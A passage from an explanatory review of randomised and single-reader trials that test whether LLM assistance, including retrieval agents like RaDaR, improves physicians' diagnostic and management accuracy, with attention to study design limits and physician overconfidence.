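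The overall gain is also the net result of many changes in both directions. Wind and colleagues used an exact McNemar's test, and their P value is consistent with 31 answers changing from wrong to right and 13 from right to wrong. The reports may have misled the radiologist on some of those 13 questions, or the radiologist may have guessed both times. A second unaided round would have shown how many answers change without help.

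The unaided round always came first, so familiarity with the questions may explain part of the gain. Wind and colleagues say that the radiologist never saw the models' answers or the answer key, but they also say that the same radiologist, a coauthor, checked the models' answers for errors. If any of that checking happened before the second round, the radiologist could have remembered the models' answers.

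Even without these problems, one person's results can't show how much other radiologists would benefit. They also can't show whether the system helps more than searching Radiopaedia directly, which a radiologist at work could do.

### What randomised trials have found

Randomised trials avoid some of these problems by comparing separate groups of doctors. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (2026) reports a trial with 97 participants and describes the earlier evidence as limited and mixed.

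*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) gave physicians GPT-4 to use on written cases. *From Tool to Teammate* tested a custom GPT that assessed each case independently, then summarized where it and the clinician agreed and disagreed. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* tested GPT-4 on decisions about patients' care instead of diagnosis. The table compares these trials with the RaDaR trial.

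| Trial | Participants | Control group used | Help tested | Difference in score (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | Conventional resources | GPT-4 | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 70 | Traditional resources | Custom GPT, giving its opinion first | 9.8 points (4.6 to 15) |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 70 | Traditional resources | Custom GPT, giving its opinion second | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
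| Chen and colleagues (RaDaR) | 76 | Internet search | RaDaR | 21.4 points (11.2 to 31.7) |
| *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* | 92 | Conventional resources | GPT-4 | 6.5 points (2.7 to 10.2) |

Goh and colleagues' trial is the clearest example of an accurate model failing to make doctors more accurate. The median score was 76% for physicians with GPT-4, 74% for physicians without it, and 92% for GPT-4 alone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, notes that Goh and colleagues suggested several explanations, including poor prompting and physicians sticking to their first impressions, but tested none of them.

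In *From Tool to Teammate*, the control group averaged 75% and the AI alone 90%, close to the corresponding scores in Goh and colleagues' trial. But clinicians working with the AI scored 82% to 85%. The AI always gave its own assessment and pointed out disagreements, which may have helped clinicians use good advice. The trials used different scoring and systems, so comparing them can't prove that this design helped.

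*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* found that the form of the advice had a large effect on physicians' accuracy in radiology cases. Compared with no advice, standard model output raised accuracy by 5.0 points and a list of possible diagnoses raised it by 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance. An agent that presents its evidence badly might help doctors less than a plain model that gives clear explanations.

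Using a model can also slow doctors down. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, another 2026 review, reports that GPT-4 added about 119 seconds per case in the management trial. In Goh and colleagues' trial, physicians with GPT-4 took slightly less time than the control group, 519 seconds compared with 565, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, though that difference wasn't statistically significant.

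The RaDaR trial had the largest gain, but physicians with RaDaR were highly confident in 65.9% of their wrong diagnoses, compared with 27.1% in the control group. They made fewer errors overall, yet they made highly confident errors in 33.3% of all cases, compared with 19.5% in the control group. This is a safety problem because a doctor who is confident in a wrong diagnosis may be less likely to order another test or ask a colleague.

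*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 101 generalist physicians each wrote care plans for six cases. They handled two cases with conventional resources and no AI, two with GPT-5.4 available through a chat window, and two with any resource they liked, including retrieval-based clinical products. Plans were better in both conditions that allowed AI.

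The difference between those two conditions doesn't measure the effect of retrieval, because physicians in the last one chose their own tools and some used no AI. In Wu and colleagues' tests of AI systems working alone, four retrieval-based clinical products outperformed the leading general models. But these products may also differ in their underlying model and design, and the cases tested care plans, not diagnostic accuracy.

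None of these trials separates the effect of retrieval from the effect of the model. In Goh and colleagues' trial and the RaDaR trial, physicians with a plain model could also search for information themselves. A retrieval agent would have to improve on that combination to justify its extra cost, but Zheng and colleagues did not test their three physicians with a plain model and their own searches.
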